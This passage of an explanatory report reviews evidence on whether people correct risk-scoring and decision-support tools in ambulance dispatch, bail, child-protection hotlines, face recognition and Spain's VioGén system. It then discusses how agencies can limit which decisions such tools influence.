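When Swedish dispatchers saw the advice, they followed it in 80.9% of situations. Dispatchers who didn't see it still chose the same patient 54.0% of the time, so the advice seems to have changed the choice in roughly 27 of every 100 situations. Blomberg and colleagues give no comparable rate for Copenhagen. Their 93.1% counts only real cardiac arrests, including those the dispatcher would have recognised without an alert.

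Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of dispatchers' choices would have been correct if they had always followed the tool. Overriding it therefore made decisions worse on average, as measured by NEWS, though some dispatchers may have had good reasons that NEWS doesn't capture. The researchers conclude from both trials that developers need to learn how to build trust in these tools, which may be right, although neither trial measured trust.

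Other differences could explain the results just as well. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had a choice to make and could discuss it with a nurse. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared while the dispatcher was talking to someone who might be panicking. The Swedish advice also affected only which patient got the ambulance, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher who acted on a false alert sent an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle to someone who might not need them. Because the trials differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. An agency could find out by changing one feature at a time, for instance by adding reasons to a randomly chosen half of the alerts.

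The data best support the explanation that Swedish dispatchers had more room to improve. They were choosing among patients who had all seemed fairly stable over the phone, and without the tool they did only slightly better than chance. The model itself was mediocre, with a C-index (the same as the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.58 to 0.75 across the outcomes it predicted. Such a model can evidently still help with a decision that people find very hard, while a better one may add little to a decision they usually get right.

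Neither trial was designed to show whether patients did better. In Copenhagen, the patient's heart started beating again in 31.8% of cases with a visible alert and 28.9% of cases without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Swedish result applies only to low-priority patients at centres where nurses assess the calls. Spangler and colleagues think a similar tool might help less-trained staff more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

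### Stroke calls and other tests on past data

Most AI research on dispatch uses past calls. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a system on 2,980 recorded calls from Bergen, Norway. Software transcribed each call, one model searched the text for signs of stroke, and another estimated the patient's risk from hospital records and prescriptions. The researchers combined the two estimates. They trained the system on two-thirds of the calls and tested it on the other third, rotating the thirds so that every call was tested. The system detected 80.6% of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of the other calls.

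The model's positive predictive value was 54.1%, but only because strokes made up 23% of the sample. Bergen's dispatch centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and it was the first to assess 831 of the stroke patients in the study's 2018–2019 records, so these patients accounted for roughly 0.7% of calls. At this base rate, the positive predictive value would be about 3%, and the centre would get some 30 false alarms a day. Iversen and colleagues warn that the 54.1% is inflated, and they have not yet tuned the model's threshold. About half of the stroke calls came from 2019, while all the non-stroke calls came from 2022, so the model may have partly learned to tell the years apart, for example from mentions of Covid.

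In the most interesting test, the model detected nine of 14 strokes that the centre's operators had missed. With so few cases, its true detection rate for such calls could be anywhere from 35% to 87%. The model also ruled out stroke in only nine of 41 calls in which operators had wrongly suspected one.

Iversen and colleagues did not compare the model's overall performance with that of the operators, because they had recently found that the usual way of scoring operators was unfair. In that earlier work, operators' sensitivity was 63.4% when the researchers counted only the codes operators had entered, but 76.8% when they also counted suspicions in the operators' notes. A model with a sensitivity of 80.6% would seem to be 17 points better than the operators by the first measure and four points better by the second.

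Medscape's *AI Improves Stroke Recognition in Emergency Calls* (2023) reports a larger test in Denmark, on 344,000 helpline calls from 2021. The model detected 63% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call handlers, and its positive predictive value was 24.9%, compared with 17.1%. Iversen and colleagues suggest that their Norwegian model may perform better because it uses medical records as well as audio. But only about 0.2% of the Danish calls concerned strokes, and at that rate the Norwegian model's positive predictive value would be below 1%. The Danish model therefore looks much better at avoiding false alarms. One of its developers told Medscape that it had not yet been tried on live calls.

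Of the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review, 13 used past data, three used simulated calls or scenarios, and only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials tested whether AI changed dispatchers' decisions on real cases. The reviewers rated all 13 retrospective studies as having a high risk of bias. The review omits the Norwegian and Danish stroke studies, but including them would raise the share of studies that used past data. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, another review, also found few prospective studies of dispatch.

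Even on past data, models don't always do better than people. Lee and colleagues describe a model by Chin and colleagues in Taiwan that identified severe road injuries with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. In Singapore, a model by Wang and colleagues assigned the right level of urgency 60.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It overestimated urgency less often (31.1% compared with 45.7%) but underestimated it more often (8.1% compared with 6.7%).

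Most newer studies also rely on past records. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used past dispatch notes from Nanning, China. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes how researchers compared a language model with recordings of old emergency calls.

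No third randomised trial of a dispatch tool seems to have been published since Lee and colleagues finished their search in August 2026, though there may be an unpublished one. Safer Care Victoria's *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest* reported promising early results in August 2021 from software that analysed the audio of emergency calls in the Australian state of Victoria, with final results due in March 2022. The following month, the Heart Foundation's *Professor Karen Smith* described a randomised trial of what appears to be the same software. Its results do not seem to have been published. If they were disappointing, the published evidence makes these tools look better than they are.

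## Do judges, caseworkers and police correct a risk score's errors?

Most rules for these tools rely on a person to catch their mistakes. That person has to override the tool when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. Frequent overrides don't prove that the person is doing either. In the Swedish ambulance trial, for example, overrides made choices slightly worse by the trial's measure.

### The Dane County bail trial

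Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial there, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the bail risk score that Utah's judges also used. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge a PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history on which they were based. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

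*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The counts below come from a longer 2024 version of the paper.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both favoured release | 510 | 543 |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended bail, judge released | 195 | 162 |
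| PSA recommended release, judge imposed bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

In cases where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it slightly over 30% of the time. Showing the judge the recommendation cut that to 24.5%, bringing roughly one more decision in 18 into line with it.

The judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing its recommendation. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% without seeing it. When the PSA recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 15% without seeing it. These shifts almost cancelled out, so about a quarter of people got cash bail whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

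It is hard to tell whether these changes were improvements, because nobody knows how the people given bail would have behaved if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. The researchers count it as a mistake to release someone who then commits a new crime or to impose bail on someone who wouldn't have committed one, but only the first kind of mistake shows up in the records.

Randomisation gets round the problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be about the same in both groups. The judge either released each of those people, which the records show, or imposed needless bail. If one group has more safe releases, it must have fewer cases of needless bail, by the same amount:

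Needless bail with PSA − needless bail without PSA = safe releases without PSA − safe releases with PSA

The method works without knowing the total amount of needless bail, but it assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption could fail if, for example, the judge told defendants how the PSA had rated them.

In Imai and colleagues' first paper, which uses slightly older outcome data, the judge released 211 people who committed a new crime and 494 who didn't when deciding without the PSA. With it, the figures were 202 and 503. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of all cases, and releases without one rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Together, the two kinds of wrong decision fell by just under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

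Using the updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the raw counts are consistent with a change of several points for better or worse. Grimon and Mills (2025) add in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge. Another judge might use the same printout differently.

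### Could the score have decided alone?

The Dane County trial had no group in which decisions were based on the PSA alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how well those decisions would have turned out. The range depends on the cases where the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation.

The judge released 195 people for whom the unseen PSA recommendation was bail, and their behaviour after release is on record. Suppose that 130 of them stayed out of trouble and 65 committed a new crime. Following the PSA would then have meant needless bail for the 130 and 65 fewer bad releases. The judge also gave bail to 89 people for whom the recommendation was release, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. If all 89 would have behaved well, following the PSA in every case would have led to 41 more cases of needless bail than the judge's decisions did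 (130 minus 89) and 65 fewer bad releases. If all 89 would have offended, it would have led to 130 more cases of needless bail and 24 more bad releases (89 minus 65). On these invented figures, following the PSA certainly leads to more needless bail, but it could lead to either more or fewer bad releases.

The real data showed the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in bad releases. An open-source language model, given the same facts about each person, also produced harsher decisions than the judge.

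Whether the judge or the PSA is preferable depends on how one weighs needless bail against a release followed by a new crime. The judge was clearly better if one case of needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one such release. Below that threshold, the data don't show which is better. The corresponding thresholds in the 2024 version are 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Many people will put the ratio for ordinary crime well below 1.78, and the estimates of these harms that Chouldechova cites imply a ratio of 0.38 or less. Anyone who accepts those estimates can't tell from this trial whether the judge or the PSA makes better decisions about new crimes.

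The researchers found no clear evidence that the judge chose the right PSA recommendations to override, so it would be an overstatement to say the judge corrected the tool's errors. People were spared the PSA's harshness mostly because the judge kept deciding much as before, which also limited any good the PSA could do.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving workers on its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Software calculates the score from county records to estimate how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. The worker then decides whether to send an investigator. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

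The county later found that its database had been returning zeros for some facts about families, so workers had seen some wrong scores. The accident offered a rare test, because it would be unethical to show workers wrong scores about real children on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the county adopted the tool, excluding calls that the law required it to investigate.

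The workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but their choice of calls changed. Among calls that met the criteria for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers coped well with scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Among cases that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points. The investigators' findings suggest this was good judgement. Of the investigated cases displayed as 11 to 15, more than half of those that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

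Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated overrated cases about as often as correctly rated cases with the same displayed score. When the software wrongly labelled a case mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that label. Some of those families probably needed a visit anyway, but others may have been investigated because of a database fault.

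The study leaves unclear whether workers noticed the score's errors. They could listen to the call and look up the family's correct history, and a worker who relied mainly on those sources would reach the same decision whatever the score. That worker would appear to correct errors without noticing any. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. Even so, the study is better evidence for human oversight than the evidence from Dane County, because these workers used the tool enough to change which families they investigated but didn't follow most of its worst underestimates.

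### A field experiment in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested whether a similar score reduces harm to children. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomised households, so a family reported twice stayed in the same group. For half the households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

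The score summarised a family's past contact with child protection and took no account of the new allegation. Managers told workers to treat the score as one piece of information, and the workers' training included cases where following it would be wrong. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation.

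Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which don't depend on what child-protection workers decide to record. Their harm index combines six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and diagnoses of maltreatment.

| Outcome | Change with the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
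| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | −16% | 0.585 |

The tool probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Injuries fell by 21%, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The index is only just statistically significant, and the researchers registered its six parts in advance but not this way of combining them. However, all six parts improved, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. In the group with the score, workers looked for it and found it temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children, and those children did no better than the comparison group.

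The gains seem to have come from workers choosing better among children with similar scores. Workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that having the family's history in one number left them more time to discuss the new allegation and whether anything at home had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. A high score may also be a poor reason to visit a family again if an investigator went last month.

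The trial had no group in which the score alone chose the families, because that would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score would have outperformed the score alone, but that estimate comes from a statistical exercise and deserves less weight than the randomised comparison.

The findings on race are weaker still. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring black children than other low-scoring children, and with the score that gap largely disappeared. But the whole trial included only 170 black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for those gaps because of a software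 error.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Some of the strongest evidence that people fail to correct machines' errors comes from laboratory studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two errors that automation bias can produce. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they act on the tool's bad advice despite information that contradicts it.

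In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid had evidently relied on it instead of checking for themselves. A hotline worker who has just listened to a call is less likely to do this than an official who opens a file only when the software flags it.

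Other experiments suggest that people are selective about which advice they accept. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but participants followed the advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group. This tendency, called selective adherence, applied equally to advice from experts and algorithms.

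The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade. None of the three experiments shows that people trust algorithms appropriately, because participants could have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much.

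Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) found something similar in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, for which 340 judges read about a hypothetical offender. The same risk information made judges less likely to jail an affluent offender and more likely to jail a poor one. In the early Dane County data, the PSA also seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. But Imai and colleagues call this only suggestive, and the data included just 400 women.

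Evidence about police is scarcer, and VioGén's overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether officers correct its errors. A London trial of live facial recognition provides better evidence. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged each match before deciding whether to stop anyone. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) found that officers rejected 16 of 42 matches as not credible, but 14 of the 22 people they did stop were the wrong person.

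### Judges who override scores

A score can also widen a racial gap if judges follow it more readily for some defendants than for others. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that this happened in Kentucky after the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that judges in whiter counties followed the score more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. For example, if judges detain 20 of every 100 low-risk black defendants and 10 of every 100 low-risk white defendants, low-risk black defendants will be underrepresented among those released, even if the score has no racial bias.

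*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether overrides are accurate by comparing bail judges who had the same algorithm but differed in how they overrode it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events. The method depends on how the court assigned cases to judges, so it rests on stronger assumptions than a randomised trial. But the results show that judging oversight by its average can mislead, because a court could have a few excellent reviewers and many whose overrides make decisions worse.

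Judges may also correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where recommended sentences were sometimes miscalculated by hand. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline workers in Allegheny County were instead worse at correcting scores that were too high. Which errors people catch may depend on which kind of mistake they fear, and an agency can't see this from its overall override rate alone.

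Judges sometimes depart from a risk score for reasons other than correcting it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia often gave young offenders lighter sentences than their risk scores implied. Young people reoffend more, so the scores may have been accurate, but many judges think young people are less to blame for their crimes. The scores brought no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. It would be unfair to blame the judges for this without first deciding whether sentences should depend on risk alone.

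### Does human oversight protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies from around the world and argues that they do harm. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the tool, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee the tool effectively. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly can't, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and let their own biases influence which advice they follow.

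Green also argues that such a rule makes it easier to adopt tools that should have been rejected, because an agency can answer doubts about a flawed tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who chose neither the tool nor the workload. Green would instead make the agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency couldn't adopt the tool without approval.

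The best reply to doubts about oversight is that it sometimes works. Allegheny County's workers kept investigating children whose scores were far too low, and Colorado's teams seem to have prevented injuries without following the score. Unlike an official who approves a score at a glance, both groups had information that the tool lacked, time to consider it, experience of deciding without a score, and authority to disagree. On this view, the remedy for poor oversight is to provide those conditions.

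This reply is plausible, but it rests on less evidence than its supporters might like. De-Arteaga and colleagues name access to the original records, time and earlier training as likely reasons for Allegheny's results, and they say plainly that they could not test them separately. The conditions stand as follows:

- **Other information.** The workers in Allegheny County and Colorado had it, and so did the judge in Dane County, whose decisions did not measurably improve. It may be necessary, but it clearly isn't enough. None of these studies gave the extra information to some reviewers and withheld it from others.
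- **Time.** Laboratory studies of tasks such as flying suggest that people rely too much on automation when they are rushed or the task is complex. The field studies did not vary the time available.
- **Training and experience.** Allegheny's workers had learned the job before the score existed. Nobody knows whether people hired later, who have never worked without it, are as good at spotting its errors.
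- **Authority.** Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" case and still rejected about a third of them. That suggests a modest obstacle doesn't stop people from disagreeing, but the study had no comparison group without the obstacle.

Laboratory experiments have also found that people show less automation bias when they must answer for their decisions. Accountability might reduce this bias more among judges, who work in public, than among dispatchers or hotline workers, but the field studies did not test this.

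Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping, given what happened in Allegheny County and Colorado, but he is right that an agency shouldn't assume its own staff can do it. The agency could test them by giving them closed cases in which some scores have been deliberately raised or lowered, and counting how many errors of each kind they catch. It could also test whether the full case file helps by giving it to only half the staff, and test the effect of having enough time in the same way. A good result would not be conclusive, because staff may behave differently when no child or defendant is at risk. But if they miss most of the planted errors, the agency would have little reason to rely on them to catch real ones.

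## How can the decisions a tool influences be limited?

An agency that can't rely on its staff to catch a tool's errors can still limit the harm by restricting which decisions the tool influences. The Swedish ambulance trial, for example, used its tool only for low-priority patients. There are several kinds of restriction, and most tools need more than one.

| What is limited | Example | How the limit tends to fail |
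|---|---|---|
| Decision | VioGén rates the danger to a woman so that police can protect her | A court uses the rating to decide something else |
| Cases | The Swedish tool ranked only adults who didn't need lights and sirens | Staff put a patient in the wrong category beforehand |
| Direction | Spanish police can raise a VioGén level but not lower it | So many cases go up that the higher levels mean less |
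| Strength | Colorado's social workers could look up a score that came with no instruction | Following the score becomes a habit |
| Consequences | A face-recognition match can start an inquiry but can't justify an arrest | Police accept weak evidence as confirmation |
| Users and data | Only certain officials can enter VioGén assessments | The result reaches people who don't know its limits |
| Place, time and volume | Los Angeles crime forecasts marked 20 boxes per shift | The 21st box gets no patrol, however risky it is |

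A tool's influence on a decision is weakest when it gives information, and grows stronger when it makes a recommendation, sets a default, or triggers an automatic action. Colorado's score was information, while the bail score in Dane County came with a recommendation. Allegheny County's "mandatory" label set a default, because a worker needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. One tool can influence decisions in several of these ways. Spanish police can change the level that VioGén assigns, but each level brings protective measures that they must then carry out, so the tool is only partly advisory.

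Limits on consequences matter because a score that is good enough for one purpose may not be for another. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers in Valencia, show this with the flag that VioGén attaches to cases with signs of possible lethal violence. In 2024, about 11,000 cases carried the flag in an average month. About 16 of the women killed by a partner or former partner each year had previously gone to the police, and the flag would identify at most 13 of them. If courts jailed every flagged man before trial, they would jail about 846 men for each killing prevented. The researchers conclude that the flag justifies more police protection but not detention. The real ratio could be higher, because they compare one month's flagged cases with a whole year's killings.

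Courts still receive VioGén's risk scores. An instruction from Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the interior ministry's security department, requires police to send the judge and prosecutor the initial rating and the answers used to calculate it. Judges can consult VioGén when they consider a restraining order or pretrial detention. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes a similar practice with the Basque police's own risk score, where judges have to weigh their own view of the danger against it. The national instruction requires police to notify the court after a routine reassessment only if the level has risen, so a judge could be relying on a high rating that police have since lowered.

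Limiting a tool by time means giving its output an expiry date. In VioGén, police must reassess an active case within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, seven days if it is high and 30 days if it is medium. For low risk, they have 60 days if a court order is in force and 90 days if not. But the old rating stays in place if the reassessment is late, so the deadlines work only if police have time to meet them.

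### Written rules and enforced limits

A written rule works if staff remember it, agree with it and expect someone to notice a breach. Software can make a breach impossible, or at least difficult. For example, a ranking tool with no access to the field that holds a patient's priority can't change that priority, even if the dispatcher or vendor wants it to.

VioGén controls access through software permissions. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), it had 33,905 users in May 2020, about a quarter of them in the justice ministry and the judiciary. Users had different permissions, and only police could register a case. Permissions can't control what a judge infers from a file after opening it.

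People also find ways around software, as some Swedish dispatchers seem to have done with the randomisation in their trial. Someone should therefore test a limit by trying to break it, preferably a person who does the job and knows which shortcuts are tempting.

Contracts mainly restrain the vendor. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to secure performance standards, audit provisions and the right to terminate before they acquire a system. An agency could also require its consent for new functions, so that a routine update doesn't turn a ranking tool into one that also recommends refusing an ambulance. These terms don't stop an employee from misusing the tool, and the right to terminate is of little use if staff no longer know how to work without the tool.

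Another approach is to separate powers, so that the people who want to use a result can't approve its use by themselves. A separate unit might run face-recognition searches, while a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. This protects people only if the judge learns how strong or weak the match was. A judge who sees only a confident summary by the investigating officer can't assess the evidence independently.

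The Council also recommends screening out some uses before considering a tool's accuracy. These include systems that decide on detention without the possibility of substantial human review, and systems that take away a person's ability to contest a decision. An agency should reject these unless it can remove the problem. Screening first is sensible because high accuracy wouldn't give a detainee any way to challenge a mistake.

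### Face-recognition matches and wrongful arrests

Face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Many American police departments have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead, so officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The rule makes sense because a search of millions of photographs is likely to find somebody who looks like the culprit even if the culprit isn't in the database.

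Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) describes how the rule failed in Detroit. State police ran a blurry image of a watch thief from a shop's camera through the software, which matched it to Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph. Their report stated in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video, and she picked him. Officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, and he spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

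The police had formally met the rule's requirements with a match and an identification, but the identification added almost no evidence. The software had already selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who compared his photograph with that man was likely to choose him too. Even a witness who saw the crime can make this mistake. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a match and a line-up in which the victim picked her photograph. In 2025, New York police jailed a man for more than two days after the same sequence, although he was about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described.

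Other departments have skipped the line-up. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by face recognition without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. The true number is probably higher, because defendants often don't learn that police used the software.

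Detroit agreed to a much better rule when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Police can't arrest someone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They also can't hold a line-up without independent, reliable evidence connecting the person to the crime. The city agreed to review earlier cases in which it had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. The rule is better because it blocks the shortcut that led to the arrests, and because a federal court kept the power to enforce the settlement for four years.

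A department could go further and build the rule into its case software. The warrant request form could require the officer to state whether face recognition produced the suspect's name. If it did, the software could block the request until the officer entered separate evidence, such as a fingerprint or phone location, and a prosecutor confirmed it. An officer could still lie on the form, but there would be a written record of the false statement.

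### How Spanish police change a VioGén level

A police officer, never the victim, completes VioGén's first assessment. The officer marks each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown, and the system assigns a level. It uses fixed rules and doesn't learn from new cases. An officer who sees signs of danger that the form doesn't cover can raise the level. Nobody can lower it by hand, so it falls only if a later assessment produces a lower result.

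The upward-only rule still leaves room for police to lower a woman's assessed risk or close her case. Officers can complete the first form again for up to 72 hours as they gather information, and only the last version counts, so they can change the answers that determine the risk level. When no court order is in force, police can also close a low-risk case if the assessor concludes that the conditions for another attack no longer exist, or a low- or medium-risk case if the woman repeatedly declines protection. An audit of the rule should therefore include changed answers and closed cases as well as changed levels.

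The often-quoted figure that officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases is old. Eticas traces it to a 2014 publication, although The New York Times later reported about the same rate. No rate seems to be public for VioGén-2, which replaced the old system. The 95% includes levels that officers thought too high but could not lower, so it shows only that officers raised about one level in 20.

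The power to raise a VioGén risk rating protects a woman only if officers use it. The Star reports that Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her at low risk, the officers accepted the rating, and he later killed her. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports that a 33-year-old woman killed in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, in January 2026 had also been given a low rating.

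The levels may be useful despite such deaths. Of 81 women killed between 2007 and 2016 after reporting abuse, 64 were at one of the two lowest levels, according to Martínez Garay and colleagues. But most women in the system are at those levels, and women at higher levels were killed at a higher rate. The researchers think VioGén works reasonably well and that nobody should expect it to prevent every murder. They are more worried about women born abroad. Relative to population, about five times as many of these women as Spanish-born women were killed after reporting abuse, yet VioGén places them disproportionately at its lower levels. The ministry says they are placed lower because they report fewer new attacks. If they are attacked as often but are more reluctant to return to the police, the system would come to underestimate their risk.

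Eticas found that the designers of an earlier version of VioGén had considered police resources when they set its thresholds. They wanted few missed cases at the lowest risk level and most serious cases rated medium or above, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the protection available. This is an understandable way to limit volume, but it means that a "low" rating partly reflected how many officers Spain had, and a woman reading it would have had no way to know that. Eticas had no access to the system's data, so its audit relied on public records and interviews. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their score, though women who agree to an interview may not be typical.

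The 2025 instruction partly addresses this by requiring police to tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves a legal record. It also gives a reason for abolishing the negligible level: some women placed there later suffered serious attacks.

VioGén's questions are now under review. El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports plans to add digital abuse, attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children, and to drop indicators that no longer predict violence. A university team in Elche is recalibrating the system and testing whether AI would improve it, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). The team's director says the ministry has ruled out letting an algorithm decide alone. That restriction would change little if officers kept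 accepting almost every risk level the system assigns. In December, Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reported that the next government would have to launch the new protocol.

### What one-way rules cost everyone else

A rule that a tool can raise a priority but never lower it can still cause harm when people are waiting for the same ambulances or officers, because moving one person up makes others wait longer.

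Suppose ten patients are waiting, two of them urgent, and an ambulance becomes free now and every ten minutes after that. If the urgent patients go first, they wait an average of 5 minutes and the other eight wait an average of 55. Suppose instead that a tool set to err on the side of caution raises three of the eight to the urgent level, and dispatchers send ambulances to patients at that level in no particular order. Each of the five patients at the urgent level then waits 20 minutes on average, and the other five wait an average of 70.

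| | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|
| Two urgent patients | 5 min | 20 min |
| Three patients whom the tool raises | 55 min | 20 min |
| Five remaining patients | 55 min | 70 min |

The tool lowered nobody's priority, but seven people wait 15 minutes longer, including the two who most needed help. The total waiting time is the same, because raising a priority doesn't add an ambulance. The change may still be worthwhile if the three patients were sicker than they seemed. But the agency has to compare their gain with the others' loss, which it can't do if it checks only the patients whose priority the tool raised.

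Spain has the same problem on a larger scale. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, reports a caseload of about 110,000 in the system. At the end of May, some 87,000 women were at low risk. If police raised 5% of them to medium, the shorter deadlines would require roughly 26,000 to 35,000 more reassessments a year, on top of the extra protection. Under the instruction, officers should record when a unit can't provide the required protection and alert someone who can assign more resources. This is better than quietly lowering a woman's risk level because it documents the shortage, but she still needs an officer who may not be available.

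Allowing officers to lower a woman's risk level would free some capacity, but it would also tempt busy units to lower levels just to reduce their workload. A reasonable compromise would let an officer propose a lower level and require a specialist from another unit to approve it. Testing would be needed to show whether this is safer than Spain's current rule, and police could start by recording the proposals without acting on them.

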